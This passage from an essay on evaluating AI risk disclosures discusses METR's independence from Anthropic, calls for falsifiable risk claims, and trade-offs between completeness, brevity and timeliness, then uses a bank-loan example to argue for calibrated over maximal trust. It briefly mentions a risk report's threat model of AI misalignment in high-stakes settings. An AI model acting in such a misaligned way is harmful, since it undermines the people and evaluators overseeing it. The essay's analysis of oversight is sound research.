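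METR's independence is also in dispute. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, and no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. He also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, which suggests that it does not merely approve what the company writes. But a company can still stop giving access to an evaluator it dislikes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the redactions were necessary to get the assessment, but suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. A subpoena would give somebody access that Anthropic could not withdraw at will.

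The way companies phrase their claims also makes disclosures hard to judge. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Even a reviewer with full access can only offer a judgement on whether a risk is "low". The bank could instead claim that "half of the past borrowers our system would refuse did repay", which an auditor could disprove if it were false.

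### When the criteria conflict

Doing well on one test can make a disclosure do worse on another. The most familiar conflict is between completeness and brevity. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment alone takes up more than 60 pages. A news story has to be far shorter. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described "Threat Model 1" as catastrophic harms, such as helping people develop biological weapons. But the report's first threat model is misalignment in high-stakes settings. The journalist may have merged two parts of a long document, which is easy to do on the day of publication.

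Detail can also conflict with plain language. In Saxon and colleagues' pilot, abstracts that covered more of the full paper, as measured by matching sentences, tended to have a more academic style (a correlation of −0.33). Coverage measured by three-word sequences had no significant relationship with style, so the conflict may not be inevitable.

Checking a disclosure thoroughly also takes time, and the disclosure can go out of date in the meantime. METR's November review concerned the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. A faster review would have been more current, but METR would have had less time to examine the internal data.

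When completeness conflicts with brevity, a workable rule is to cut a detail only if recipients' beliefs stay true and their decisions get no worse. Under this rule, the bank can drop the hyper-parameters from its letter, but not the postcode penalty, which takes one sentence to explain. The rule does not help when completeness conflicts with secrecy, because the discloser may have good reason to withhold something that recipients need. The discloser can then at least state that something is missing, as METR did.

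### Why more trust is the wrong target

Companies often judge a disclosure by whether people trust the system more after reading it. Mei and colleagues ask whether the goal of such work is to empower users or just to ease their concerns. They observe that some research claims to address trust but only persuades people to use a system, without showing that the system is trustworthy. A company benefits from that persuasion even if the system is bad.

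A better measure is *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with a system's reliability. Suppose the bank's loan officers see the system's recommendation before they decide. Of every 100 applications, 80 are ordinary, and the system is right on 90% of those. The other 20 are unusual, and it is right on only half. Officers who decide for themselves are right 75% of the time on both kinds. The bank tries two disclosures, a leaflet praising the system and a note giving its accuracy on each kind of application.

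| What officers receive | How often they follow the system on ordinary applications | How often they follow it on unusual ones | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 70% | 80 |
| Leaflet | 100% | 100% | 82 |
| Accuracy note | 90% | 20% | 85 |

Officers make the best decisions with the note, following the system on 76 applications out of 100 instead of all of them. A bank that measured only trust would choose the leaflet, because it produces the most trust.

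A disclosure should sometimes increase trust. Participants in Erlei and colleagues' experiment relied too little even on a system they knew to be good, so a disclosure that persuaded them to delegate more would have improved their calibration.

Researchers need to compare people's trust with the system's performance case by case, because someone with an accurate overall impression can still trust it too much or too little in particular cases. The bank's system gives the right answer on 82% of all applications, but an officer who knows only this figure will trust it too little on ordinary applications and far too much on unusual ones. Researchers also need to observe whether people follow the system's advice, as well as asking how much they trust it.

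This is harder to measure than trust alone, because it requires knowing which decisions were right. To find out which refusals were right, the bank would have to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants its system rejects, and accept the losses on those who do not repay.
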